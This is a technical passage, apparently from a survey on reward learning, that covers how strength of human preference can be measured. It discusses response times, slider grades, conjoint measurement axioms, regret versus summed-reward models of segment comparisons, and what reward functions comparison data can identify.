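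Using response times to measure strength of preference adds the assumption that the relationship between perceived difference and response time is the same for every pair. Long answers take longer to read even when one is much better than the other, so a strong preference between them could look weak.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a more specific model, called drift-diffusion. Evidence accumulates as a random walk whose average speed, the drift, equals the reward difference. The person chooses when the walk reaches +1/2 or −1/2. If P is the probability of reaching the upper boundary and T is the average response time, the average endpoint is P − 1/2. Since this also equals the drift times T,

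$$\text{reward difference}=\frac{P-1/2}{T}.$$

With a reward difference of 2, the labeler chooses the better response 88 percent of the time and takes 0.19 units of time on average, and dividing 0.38 by 0.19 recovers the difference of 2. A more cautious labeler, with boundaries twice as far from the start and a drift of 1, would also choose the better response 88 percent of the time but take four times as long. Response times can therefore distinguish caution from drift. But if inattention lowers the drift, they cannot distinguish a small reward difference from a large one that the labeler barely noticed.

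*ResponseRank* groups comparisons, for example by labeler, orders each group from fastest to slowest, and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps. Only the order within each group matters, so the method does not have to specify how time depends on strength, and a labeler who is slow on every comparison does not distort the result. In simulations, the method matched the performance of Bradley–Terry models while using 61 to 83 percent as much data, but the simulated response times had a relationship with strength built in.

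On the real MultiPref data, response times performed poorly as a measure of strength, perhaps because labelers also had to rate and justify their preferences. When the same method instead used labelers' own descriptions of their preferences as slight or clear, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models, was only 0.6 percentage points higher than with Bradley–Terry, a difference that was not statistically significant. When it used agreement among the four labelers of each pair, accuracy was 3.0 points higher than with Bradley–Terry. But agreement is the share of labelers who chose the same response, and the benchmark tests which response a model scores highest, so this gain does not show that agreement measures strength.

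### Graded answers

Developers can also ask labelers to rate how strongly they prefer one option to another. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had people compare two robot paths with a slider. In their model, a person who answers without noise moves the slider in proportion to the difference in reward, until it reaches the end. They prove that, for the same questions, noiseless slider answers never give a larger worst-case error than noiseless choices. Slider answers also led to better learning in a driving simulation and two user studies.

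The assumption of proportionality can be tested. If a person places the slider at 0.3 for A over B and 0.2 for B over C, they should place it at 0.5 for A over C. If they reliably choose 0.4 instead, the positions are not proportional to the differences. The positions might still put the differences in the right order, in which case the developer can treat them as answers to difference questions. The slider cannot distinguish between differences that are large enough to reach its end. The difference needed to reach the end also varies between people, so two people who choose the same position may not have equally strong preferences.

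Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, reach the opposite conclusion about grades. Under their model, once there are enough comparisons, counting each option's wins is less likely to rank the options incorrectly than adding up its grades. Suppose a slight preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 3, A beats B in 55 percent of comparisons, and half of the preferences for each option are strong. Adding up the grades then takes about 25 percent more comparisons than counting wins to rank A first equally reliably.

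The result follows from the model's assumption that a strong grade is equally likely whether the two options are nearly equal or far apart. Under this assumption, the grades contain no information about strength of preference, so discarding them removes only noise. The result does not apply if people tend to give larger grades to larger differences.

Xu and colleagues also tested the two methods on movie ratings, treating the difference between a person's ratings of two movies as a graded comparison. For each pair of movies, they used 70 percent of the comparisons to decide which movie people preferred, then predicted the direction of the rest. Counting wins predicted better than adding grades, but this test favors counting wins even if the grades measure strength perfectly. If 60 people slightly prefer one movie and 40 strongly prefer the other, counting wins gives the right direction for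 60 percent of them, and adding grades may give it for only 40 percent.

### Whether the methods agree

If these methods measure the same thing, they should rank one person's preference differences in the same order. Their numbers can differ, because each scale has its own zero and unit. In a difference structure, two scales that rank all the differences in the same order are identical apart from zero and unit. So if two methods really disagree, they will rank some pair of improvements in opposite orders.

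Existing evidence shows that the measures tend to rise together. *Time will tell* describes a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee estimated utilities from lottery choices that split almost evenly. In the remaining choices, people picked the option with the higher utility more often when the utility difference was larger. In a 1937 study of favorite colors, choices were faster and more consistent when people's ratings of the colors were further apart. These tendencies are averages, so many particular pairs could still reverse them. The mixed MultiPref results suggest that at least some of these signals are poor measures of strength in practice.

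A disagreement between the two methods can sometimes be explained. Suppose difference questions place the gentle answer halfway between the worst and the best, but its break-even chance is 0.71. If the labeler's attitude to risk explains the difference and follows the square-root rule, an answer a quarter of the way up should have a break-even chance of 0.5. The developer can test this prediction and check whether the same rule holds for other prompts. If it holds for medical answers but not for poems, either the labeler's attitude to risk depends on the subject or one of the questions measures something else. If response times don't match the results of either method, reading time and ease of judgment are likely causes.

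Even if lottery utilities and difference judgments consistently disagreed, the developer could defend using either scale. Lottery utilities suit a choice between policies whose answers vary, provided that the labeler's attitude to risk should count. Difference judgments are better when the developer can make only one of two guaranteed improvements and wants to know which is bigger.

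## How conjoint measurement turns order into an additive scale

Ordinary binary choices can also produce an interval scale, without lotteries or questions about differences, if the options combine two or more qualities. Suppose a developer can separately vary the accuracy and kindness of an answer about the mole. If two answers differ only in accuracy, the labeler's choice shows only which level of accuracy the labeler prefers. If one answer is more accurate and the other is kinder, the choice shows which advantage the labeler values more. Conjoint measurement is the theory of when such choices determine a numerical score for each level of each quality.

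The theory answered an old objection to measurement in psychology. Physicists can measure length because they can place rods end to end. In 1940, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that psychological attributes could not be measured because nobody could combine them like this. Even when people can combine options, their preferences may not behave like lengths. In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, someone prefers three pairs of pants to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of pants. Adding three pairs of pants to both options reverses the preference, whereas adding equal rods to two others never changes which is longer. The economist Gérard Debreu showed how to measure without combining objects end to end in 1960, as did the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey in 1964.

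### Matching one quality against another

Let accuracy be the percentage of an answer's claims that are correct, and kindness the percentage of readers on a panel who call its tone kind. These percentages only label the levels of accuracy and kindness, and the scores for those levels will come entirely from the labeler's choices.

The developer starts with an answer that is 70 percent accurate and 20 percent kind, written 70/20, and takes the improvement in accuracy from 70 to 80 as the unit. The developer then looks for an improvement in kindness that the labeler values equally. To find it, the developer asks the labeler to compare 80/20 with 70/30, 70/40 and so on, and narrows down the level of kindness at which the labeler's preference switches, just as one finds a break-even chance. Suppose it switches at 30, so that the labeler finds 70/30 exactly as good as 80/20. Raising kindness from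 20 to 30 is then worth one unit.

The developer repeats the procedure from the new level. If 70/45 is as good as 80/30, raising kindness from 30 to 45 is worth another unit, because it offsets the same improvement in accuracy, from 70 to 80. If 70/70 is as good as 80/45, raising kindness from 45 to 70 is worth one more. The levels 20, 30, 45 and 70 form a standard sequence, meaning that they are separated by equal steps in value. Counting these steps measures value in the same way that counting identical rods laid end to end measures length.

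We can now use one step in kindness, from 20 to 30, to measure accuracy. If 88/20 is as good as 80/30, and 94/20 is as good as 88/30, then the accuracy levels 70, 80, 88 and 94 are also equally spaced in value.

| Score | Accuracy | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% |
| 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% |

The scores predict choices the labeler has not yet made. The answers 94/30 and 80/70 both total 4, so the labeler should find them equally good. An answer that is 88 percent accurate and 50 percent kind should beat both, because 50 lies between the kindness levels that score 2 and 3. To score a kindness level of 50 more exactly, the developer can start again with a smaller unit, such as the improvement in accuracy from 70 to 75.

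Bouyssou and Pirlot describe the same kind of trade-off for a consultant choosing an office. The consultant would accept five more minutes of commuting if the share of clients living nearby rose from 70 to 78 percent. Starting from 78 percent, the consultant would need a rise to 88 percent to accept the same five minutes. The 8-point rise and the 10-point rise are therefore worth the same to the consultant.

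Decision analysts seldom use standard sequences. The method needs finely graded levels, and people have to compare invented options that they may find hard to imagine. It also relies on judgments that two options are equally good, which tend to be less firm than preferences. An error in one match also affects the rest of the sequence. If the labeler had mistakenly put the first match at 33 percent kindness, the developer would have used 80/33 to find the next level.

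### The axioms

The procedure works only if the labeler's preferences meet certain conditions. Let (a, k) be an answer with accuracy level a and kindness level k, let ≽ mean "at least as good as," and let ~ mean "equally good." Preferences must form a weak order, meaning they are complete and transitive.

They must also satisfy independence. If one level of accuracy is at least as good as another at some level of kindness, it must be at least as good at every level of kindness:

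$$(a,k)\succeq(b,k)\ \Rightarrow\ (a,l)\succeq(b,l).$$

The same must hold with the two qualities swapped. Many diners violate independence when they choose a main course and a wine, because they prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Bouyssou and Pirlot note that many writers blame such failures on a poor choice of qualities. For example, if someone wants pizza today only when tomorrow's meal is steak, the analyst should perhaps treat variety as a separate quality.

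Double cancellation is harder to grasp. It requires that

$$(a,l)\succeq(b,k)\ \text{ and }\ (b,m)\succeq(c,l)\ \Rightarrow\ (a,m)\succeq(c,k).$$

The name comes from the two terms that cancel when the value of an answer is a sum. Let f(a) be the score for accuracy and g(k) the score for kindness. The two premises become f(a) + g(l) ≥ f(b) + g(k) and f(b) + g(m) ≥ f(c) + g(l). Adding them and canceling f(b) and g(l), which appear on both sides, leaves f(a) + g(m) ≥ f(c) + g(k).

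The standard sequences rely on double cancellation. The answers 88/30 and 80/45 both total 3, but the developer never asked the labeler to compare them, and weak order and independence do not guarantee a tie. The labeler did find 80/30 as good as both 88/20 and 70/45, so 88/20 and 70/45 are tied. The labeler also found 70/30 as good as 80/20. Double cancellation, applied in both directions to these two ties, implies that 88/30 and 80/45 are tied too.

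Solvability requires enough levels to make exact matches. If (a, k) is at least as good as (b, l), and (b, l) is at least as good as (c, k), there must be an accuracy level d such that (d, k) ~ (b, l). The same must hold for kindness. Luce and Tukey assumed a stronger version, in which a match always exists, so enough kindness could make up for any loss of accuracy, however dangerous. The weaker version requires a match only when the available levels give one answer that is too good and another that is not good enough. Someone who always puts accuracy first, and considers kindness only to break ties, violates even the weaker version, because no gain in kindness offsets a loss of accuracy.

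The last axiom, called the Archimedean axiom, requires any standard sequence that stays between two fixed levels to be finite. Enough equal steps must therefore pass any level, so no improvement can be infinitely more valuable than another.

### The theorem and its uniqueness

If preferences satisfy these axioms, and each quality affects at least some choices, there are scores f for accuracy and g for kindness such that

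$$(a,k)\succeq(b,l)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad f(a)+g(k)\ge f(b)+g(l).$$

This is an additive representation. Weak order, independence, double cancellation and the Archimedean axiom all follow from it, so anyone who violates one of them cannot have additive scores. Solvability does not follow, because it concerns which options are available. Someone can add scores even if the available answers never match exactly.

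The scores are unique except for one unit, shared by both qualities, and a separate zero for each. Any other pair of scores that fits must have the form

$$f'(a)=\alpha f(a)+\beta,\qquad g'(k)=\alpha g(k)+\gamma,$$

where α is positive. The construction shows why. Once the developer has picked a starting answer and a unit, the labeler's choices determine every later level in the sequence. Adding 10 to every accuracy score would change no comparison. But doubling the accuracy scores alone would give 80/20 a total of 2 and 70/30 a total of 1, although the labeler finds them equally good.

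Accuracy and kindness are measured in the same unit, so an improvement in one can be compared with an improvement in the other. But each scale has its own arbitrary zero, so we can't tell whether an answer's accuracy contributes more to its value than its kindness does. Length has a natural zero, but this procedure measures only the distances between levels, much as a calendar counts years from an arbitrary start.

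Asking whether accuracy is more important than kindness also makes no sense without specifying the levels. In the example, raising accuracy from 70 to 94 is worth three times as much as raising kindness from 20 to 30, but raising kindness from 20 to 70 is worth three times as much as raising accuracy from 70 to 80. Bouyssou and Pirlot say that setting weights by asking people which quality matters more is a common but critical mistake.

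Unlike scores fitted to choice frequencies, these scores do not depend on labelers' errors. The information about distance comes from what the developer compares, so a labeler who never makes a mistake is ideal.

Debreu's topological proof assumes that the levels of each quality form a continuum and that preferences change continuously along it. Luce and Tukey's algebraic axioms are more general because they also allow levels spaced apart like whole numbers.

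With three or more qualities, double cancellation is no longer a separate assumption, because it follows from a stronger form of independence. This form requires the trade-off between accuracy and kindness to be the same at every level of, say, brevity. Suppose some improvement in brevity is worth exactly as much as raising accuracy from 70 to 88. Since 88/20 is as good as 70/45, the improvement is also worth as much as raising kindness from 20 to 45. Therefore 88/30 is as good as 70/30 with the added brevity, and 80/45 is as good as 80/20 with the added brevity. The labeler found 70/30 as good as 80/20, and by independence they remain tied when both are made equally briefer. So 88/30 is as good as 80/45, a conclusion that required double cancellation when there were only two qualities.

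### A ranking that no sum can produce

Suppose a labeler ranks nine answers from worst (1) to best (9):

| | Low kindness | Medium kindness | High kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low accuracy** | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Medium accuracy** | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| **High accuracy** | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The ranks increase along every row and down every column, so the labeler always prefers more accuracy and more kindness. The ranking is transitive and satisfies independence, but no additive scores fit it.

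The answer ranked 3 beats the one ranked 2, so raising accuracy from low to medium is worth more than raising kindness from low to medium. The answer ranked 8 beats the one ranked 7, so raising accuracy from medium to high is worth more than raising kindness from medium to high. If the values of accuracy and kindness add, raising accuracy from low to high must be worth more than raising kindness from low to high. Yet the answer with high accuracy and low kindness ranks 4, below the answer with low accuracy and high kindness, which ranks 5.

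The labeler is still being rational. They may find a highly accurate answer hard to take when its tone is cold, so accuracy is worth less to them without kindness. The ranks themselves are a valid utility function for the nine answers, but no separate scores for accuracy and kindness can add up to it.

If the labeler swaps the answers ranked 4 and 5, additive scores do exist. Accuracy scores of 0, 6 and 9 and kindness scores of 0, 5 and 7 give these totals:

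| | Low kindness | Medium kindness | High kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low accuracy** | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| **Medium accuracy** | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| **High accuracy** | 9 | 14 | 16 |

A single binary choice can therefore decide whether an additive scale is possible. In *A Model of Riskless Choice* (1956), Adams and Fagot derived the double-cancellation condition and gave a similar counterexample, eight years before Luce and Tukey published their theorem. They also stated that weak order, independence and double cancellation together guarantee additive scores for a 3-by-3 table.

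### Finite sets of options

Larger tables can fail to fit an additive scale in ways that double cancellation does not detect. In 1964, the logician Dana Scott gave conditions that cover every finite case. They apply to any list of comparisons in which the left option is at least as good as the right. If every level of every quality appears equally often on both sides, an additive scale gives the two sides the same total score, so every comparison must be a tie.

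The ranking that failed breaks this rule with a list of three:

| Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|
| Medium accuracy, low kindness | Low accuracy, medium kindness |
| High accuracy, medium kindness | Medium accuracy, high kindness |
| Low accuracy, high kindness | High accuracy, low kindness |

Each column contains every level of accuracy and every level of kindness once, but none of the comparisons is a tie. In *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability*, Narens (1974) calls the rule for lists of up to k comparisons the kth cancellation axiom. A complete preference relation on a finite set has additive scores exactly when it satisfies the rule for lists of every length. Adams and Fagot had stated the same rule in an appendix but believed it was not sufficient for additive scores.

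For any maximum list length, some finite set of preferences passes every check up to that length but fails on a list with one more comparison. For a table of a given size, checking lists up to some maximum length is enough, but finding that length is a hard combinatorial problem.

Instead of checking lists, a developer can write each choice as an inequality between sums of unknown scores, such as f(medium) + g(low) > f(low) + g(medium). Linear programming, a standard computer method, can then determine whether any scores satisfy all the inequalities. If none do, the developer can look for scores that contradict as few choices as possible, or ask the labeler to reconsider some answers.

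When scores do exist, a finite set usually allows many different scales. After the swap, the nine-answer ranking requires medium accuracy to score more than halfway between low and high. If low accuracy scores 0 and high accuracy scores 100, medium accuracy can score 51, with kindness scores of 0, 50 and 60, or 98, with kindness scores of 0, 97.5 and 99. Both sets of scores give the same ranking of all nine answers. That ranking shows more about medium accuracy than a ranking of the three accuracy levels alone could, but it is far from enough to determine an interval scale.

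Some tables show even less. In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, one quality has three levels and the other has two. On a scale from 0 to 3, the middle level of the first quality can score either 1 or 2. Any other value between 0 and 3 would also work, because the score for the other quality can adjust to fit.

Narens proves that certain infinite structures with unique scales are limits of sequences of finite ones, so the scale becomes more nearly unique as the developer adds levels. Exact ties also narrow the range of possible scales, because a tie gives an equation rather than an inequality. The standard sequences above have only 16 combinations of levels, but their scores are unique apart from the choice of unit and zeros. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when finite structures have this property. But exact ties between chatbot answers are likely to be rare, and forced choices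 cannot record them.

### Chance, errors and experiments

Small tables provide weak tests of additivity. Only 1,512 of the 362,880 strict rankings of nine options in a 3-by-3 table satisfy independence, but most labelers would pass because nearly everyone prefers more accuracy and more kindness. Fixing those preferences leaves 42 rankings, of which 36 satisfy double cancellation, so someone who picked one of the 42 at random would have a six-in-seven chance of passing. Larger tables are stricter because every 3-by-3 table within them must satisfy double cancellation, and a 4-by-4 table contains 16 of these while a 5-by-5 table contains 100.

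Errors can make additive preferences look nonadditive. Suppose a labeler's true ranking is the one after the swap, and they answer each of the three comparisons that test double cancellation once, with a 10 percent chance of error on each. Their answers will violate double cancellation about 9 percent of the time. In most of these cases, the only error is in the comparison between the accurate but unkind answer and the kind but inaccurate one.

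Adams and Fagot compare the person to a balance that cannot detect very small differences in weight. They suggest revising the theory if the deviations are regular and attributing them to limited discrimination if they are random, but they see no rigid rule for deciding which applies. Repeating the comparisons helps to decide. If the labeler gives the violating answer 80 times out of 100 on each of the three comparisons, error is a poor explanation. At 55 times out of 100, each majority is only one standard error above an even split. Since 2001, the statistician George Karabatsos and others have developed tests that treat the axioms as limits on the true choice frequencies and check whether the observed frequencies depart from those limits by more than chance would explain.

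These tests use errors only to judge which option a person really prefers. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, they do not convert the size of a majority into a distance between scores.

Adams and Fagot also describe an experiment designed to test whether human preferences are additive. Participants imagined they were employers choosing an executive. Each applicant had one of four levels of intelligence and one of four levels of ability to handle people, which makes 16 applicants and 120 pairs. In 84 of those pairs, one applicant is at least as good in both respects and better in at least one, so the choice is easy to predict. In the other 36, one applicant is more intelligent and the other is better at handling people. Researchers can test the additive model by checking how well it predicts the choices in these 36 pairs, leaving out any choices that already follow from transitivity.

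Tversky's experiments on transitivity also provide evidence about additivity, since additive scores cannot produce a cycle. In the experiment with college applicants, participants chose the applicant with less intellectual ability 78 percent of the time when comparing neighboring applicants, but only 4 percent when comparing the two extremes. If values add, and the gain in the other two qualities outweighs the loss in intellectual ability at each of the four steps, the total gain must outweigh the total loss.

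In Ranyard and colleagues' reanalysis, the best-supported model for 26 of 90 people ruled out any mixture of rankings. Additive scores also cannot account for these people's choices, even if the scores changed from moment to moment. But Tversky designed both sets of options to produce cycles, so neither result shows how common nonadditive preferences are.

People who pass these tests may still violate double cancellation. Tversky's main series cannot test for this, because double cancellation applies only to options that share levels, and no two gambles in the series share a prize or a chance of winning. Perline and colleagues tested cancellation conditions, but not on preferences. To find out whether labelers' preferences for accuracy and kindness are additive, a developer would have to present every combination of accuracy and kindness levels.

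### Adding, multiplying and strength of preference

Even perfect data from an unlimited range of options cannot show that a labeler adds values rather than multiplying them. We can replace the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the standard sequences with 1, 2, 4 and 8, and multiply the scores for accuracy and kindness instead of adding them. The answers 80/45 and 94/20, which both totaled 3, now both score 8 (2 × 4 and 8 × 1). Every tie and preference stays the same, because logarithms turn multiplication back into addition.

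The two descriptions give different sizes for the same improvement. In the additive one, raising accuracy from 70 to 80 adds 1 to the score at any level of kindness. In the multiplicative one, it adds 1 when kindness is 20 and 4 when kindness is 45. The two descriptions can also rank averages differently. A coin toss between 70/20 and 80/45 has an average additive score of 1.5, below the 2 for 80/30, but an average multiplicative score of 4.5, above the 4 for 80/30. The choices that determined an interval scale for each quality therefore do not determine which policy is better.

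Multiplicative and additive forms are interchangeable only when all the factors are positive. For example, if an answer with no correct claims is worthless however kind it is, its accuracy factor is zero. Kindness then makes no difference at that level of accuracy but does at others. This violates independence, so no additive scores fit.

A developer who treats additive scores as strength of preference must also assume that an improvement in one quality is equally large at every level of the other. The developer can test this with a difference question, such as whether raising accuracy from 70 to 80 is a bigger improvement for an unkind answer or a kind one. Adams and Fagot see no reason to assume in advance that their scale matches those obtained from choices under risk or from judgments of how difficult a choice is, and they treat agreement as an empirical hypothesis.

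Lotteries provide another test. One coin toss gives either the best answer in the standard sequences, 94/70, or the worst, 70/20. A second gives either 94/20 or 70/70. Both tosses offer an even chance of each accuracy level and of each kindness level, so both have an average additive score of 3. A labeler whose lottery utilities are additive should therefore be indifferent between them. A labeler who wants above all to avoid an answer that is both inaccurate and unkind will prefer the second toss, even if their choices between single answers satisfy every axiom of conjoint measurement.

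## Whether rewards add across qualities, time steps and prompts

Reward learning often treats value as a sum. A developer may score a response by adding points for helpfulness and harmlessness, score a conversation by adding the rewards for its turns, and score a model by adding up its results across prompts. A person's preferences may fit one of these sums but not another, and each sum requires different comparisons to test.

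### Qualities

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate reward for each value and describes a person's value system as a set of weights on these rewards. The paper tests this method in simulations of firefighting and route choice, which cannot show whether real people's values combine by addition.

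If a reward is a weighted sum of two qualities with fixed weights, a gain in one quality raises the reward by the same amount whatever the level of the other. Detail usually makes advice about a mole more helpful, but it makes an answer worse if the answer tells the reader to cut the mole off at home. A developer can test for this by asking a labeler to compare detailed and brief versions of safe advice, then detailed and brief versions of dangerous advice. If the labeler prefers detail in the first pair and brevity in the second, the choices violate the independence condition of conjoint measurement, and no sum of separate scores for detail and safety can reproduce them.

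Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, give a similar condition for choice frequencies. Suppose one change to an option affects one quality, and another change affects a different quality. The condition requires that the frequency of choosing the original over a version with both changes depend only on the frequencies for the versions with one change each. They combine this with a matching condition on chains of comparisons and a rich enough supply of options. Together, these imply that

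$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \big[h_i(x_i)-h_i(y_i)\big]\Big),$$

where $h_i$ scores the level of quality i and σ is a link function, such as the logistic one in the Bradley–Terry model. Each $h_i$ can have any shape. A linear reward is more restrictive, because it also requires equal steps in a quality to be worth equal amounts.

Cousins and colleagues fitted models of this kind to people's choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. For one participant, the difference between no dependents and one mattered much more than the difference between one and two, which is incompatible with a linear reward but not with an additive one. In the fitted model, the years of life a patient would gain also counted only when the patient had no dependents, which is incompatible with any additive reward.

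The evidence for this interaction is modest. The model that allowed it predicted 78 percent of the participant's held-out choices, compared with 76 percent for a linear model, and results varied by more than two percentage points between repeated tests. Across all 15 participants in the same study, both kinds of model averaged 90 percent. A linear model can therefore predict choices well even if it wrongly describes how someone combines qualities. A stricter test would vary only the years gained, first for patients without dependents and then for patients with them.

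### Interactions that depend on the scale

Two qualities can interact on the Bradley–Terry scale but not on another scale. Suppose people choose a more accurate version of an answer over the original 90 percent of the time, and choose a kinder version over the original just as often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each improvement adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the score. If the improvements add, people should choose a version with both over the original 98.8 percent of the time.

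If it instead wins 99.5 percent of the time, the log odds are about 5.3 rather than 4.4, so with a logistic link kindness seems to be worth more in an accurate answer. A normal link predicts 99.5 percent from the same two frequencies without any interaction, so the apparent interaction may come entirely from the choice of link.

The developer can avoid choosing a link by asking people to compare the accurate answer with the version that is both accurate and kind. If the values add and choice frequencies depend only on differences in value, the kinder version should also win 90 percent of the time in this comparison, whatever the link. If it wins 97 percent of the time, an additive reward cannot fit the choices with any link.

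Even then, the values may add. Factual errors might distract labelers from an answer's tone, so they judge kindness more consistently when answers are accurate. Among accurate answers, the kinder one would then win more often, even if the difference in kindness were the same. A reversal, such as preferring detail in safe advice and brevity in dangerous advice, is better evidence of an interaction. It depends only on which option people prefer, so no increasing change of scale can remove it.

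### Time steps

When an agent acts over many steps, labelers usually compare short segments of its behavior. The standard model adds up the rewards in each segment and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the two totals. In 2022, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* argued that people do not judge segments this way. In its main example, an agent loses one point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. One segment moves two steps toward the goal and another moves two steps away. Both total −2, so the standard model predicts an even split, although most people would presumably prefer the first.

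The paper proposed that people choose by regret, the amount of reward that a segment's decisions give up compared with the best possible decisions. When actions have certain outcomes,

$$\text{regret}=V(\text{start})-\big[\text{sum of rewards}+V(\text{end})\big],$$

where V is the highest total reward available from a position onward. If the agent starts five steps from the goal, V(start) is −5. Moving toward the goal gives −2 for the two steps and leaves three more, for a total of −5 and a regret of 0. Moving away gives −2 and leaves seven more steps, for a total of −9 and a regret of 4.

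To compare the models, the researchers taught people a delivery game in which a van earned and lost money on a grid, then collected 1,812 comparisons of segments from 50 people. The average prediction error, measured by the same loss that developers use to fit rewards, was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50 percent every time. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favor the segment that left the van in a better position.

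The experiment is good evidence that people look beyond the end of a segment. It doesn't show whether their own values add over time, because the researchers gave them a reward that did. Regret also relies on a sum, which includes the best possible future as well as the segment.

Complete trajectories provide a better test of additivity, because nothing happens afterward for people to consider. Suppose a labeler prefers a conversation that opens with an apology to one that opens with a summary, when everything after the opening is the same. If each turn has its own fixed reward, the preference must hold for every shared continuation. But the labeler might prefer the summary if the continuation contained five more apologies. A developer could still add rewards across turns by letting each turn's reward depend on the whole conversation so far, but additivity would then rule out almost no preferences,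 since the last turn's reward could equal the value of the entire conversation.

### What followed from the regret model

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if developers assume people choose by summed reward but people choose by regret, the developers learn the optimal advantage of each action. This is zero for the best action in a situation and negative for any other, by the amount of future reward that the action gives up. A segment's regret is the negative of the sum of its advantages, so the usual fitting procedure finds advantages, which developers then treat as rewards.

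This mistake can be harmless. If the best actions in every situation score zero and all others score less, the highest possible total is zero, and only a policy that always takes a best action reaches it. The best policies are then the same as under the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest this is one reason the standard method often works even though it describes people poorly. But estimated advantages contain errors. If the errors give a loop of actions a positive total, the agent can score more by repeating the loop forever than by finishing the task.

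Advantages are also a poor record of what people value, because they depend on the situation in which people judged the behavior. In the example of the agent and the goal, a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. If the developer moves the goal, an agent that follows those advantages may walk away from it, whereas the original penalty of one point per step still applies.

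The same ambiguity affects conversations with chatbots. A labeler may judge a reply alone or by the best conversation it could lead to. If they judge it by the best conversation, the fitted score is an advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is the right policy. If they judge only the reply, this policy ignores later turns. The difference disappears when the task is a single response to a single prompt.

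Later work found that people can switch between these ways of judging. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed participants the summed reward or regret of each segment, trained them to use one of these measures, or changed only the wording of the question. The first two methods brought choices close to the intended model. Changing the question had significant effects only for some models in some settings. In a follow-up experiment, people trained on one task and tested on another failed to conform to one of the models in the new task, perhaps because of fatigue. A developer therefore cannot assume that a fitted reward reflects a fixed way of judging behavior, because the instructions partly determine what people compare.

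Summed reward is still the standard assumption in most existing work, according to *SP3O* (2026). The paper proposes a model between summed reward and regret that accounts for what may happen after a segment without requiring all the regret model's assumptions.

### Rewards that trajectory comparisons cannot separate

Even if people choose by summed reward, several reward functions can fit the same choices. Suppose a developer adds two points to every step in the example above, so that each step earns 1 point instead of losing 1. When two segments have the same number of steps, their totals rise equally, so the choice frequencies don't change. But the best policy now avoids the goal forever to keep collecting points. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes this as a problem for any task that can end after different numbers of steps.

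Comparing segments of different lengths can reveal a constant added to the reward of every step. Adding two points per step raises the total of a three-step segment by six points but that of a two-step segment by only four, which changes how often people should choose the longer one. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result. They assume that choice frequencies follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known level of noise, and that people can compare any possible segments, including an empty one. Under these assumptions, the frequencies determine the exact reward of every possible step.

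Comparisons between whole trajectories determine less about the reward, because a developer can move reward between steps without changing any total. Suppose an assistant asks a clarifying question, which earns 0, and then gives a good answer, which earns 3. The comparisons would be the same if the question earned 2, the answer earned 1, and every other event that could follow the question also earned 2 less. A developer therefore cannot tell from choices between whole conversations how much of the value comes from the question.

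This change is called potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ to each state and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Here a is the action and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay. In the sum of discounted rewards, each state's Φ is added once and subtracted once, except for the starting state's, which is the only term left. If Φ is the same for every starting state, the change shifts every trajectory's total by the same amount. The table gives the ambiguities for four sources of data.

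| What people compare | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Segments, with exact choice frequencies | Changes to impossible steps |
| Whole trajectories, with exact choice frequencies | Potential shaping; changes to steps the agent can never reach |
| Whole trajectories, with error-free answers | Both of these; multiplying every reward by the same positive number; possibly others |
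| Lotteries over whole trajectories, with error-free answers | Potential shaping; changes to unreachable steps; multiplying every reward by the same positive number |

Potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number never change which policy is best, so a developer who wants only the best policy can ignore them. Rewards for unreachable steps matter if the agent is later used where it can reach those steps. If a developer trains an assistant that cannot send email and later gives it that ability, the comparisons provide no evidence about the reward for sending an email.

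Error-free choices between single trajectories only rank the trajectories. This is a more serious problem when outcomes involve chance, because a ranking cannot show whether a gamble between a good outcome and a bad one is better than a safe action. Choices between lotteries can show this.

A discount factor can also be impossible to recover. If every comparison covers a single step, the choices are the same whether later rewards count fully or hardly at all. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the developer already knows the discount factor.

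### Prompts

Comparisons of responses to the same prompt do not show how much a gain on one prompt is worth compared with a gain on another. Whitfill and Slocum use this gap to prove that knowing only which response is preferred in each comparison is not enough to select the best model.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the second. Two sets of preferences can agree on this but differ on how much each gain is worth. If the gain on the first prompt is worth 3 and the gain on the second is worth 1, model 1 is better overall. If the values are reversed, model 2 is better. Both sets of preferences produce identical comparison data, so any algorithm selects the same model in both cases and must be wrong in one of them.

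The result doesn't depend on answers being binary. A person could choose directly between the two models, and that single choice would show which gain is larger. Whitfill and Slocum prove that if preferences over models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, there is a reward r(x, y) for each response y to each prompt x such that people prefer the model with the higher value of

$$\sum_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

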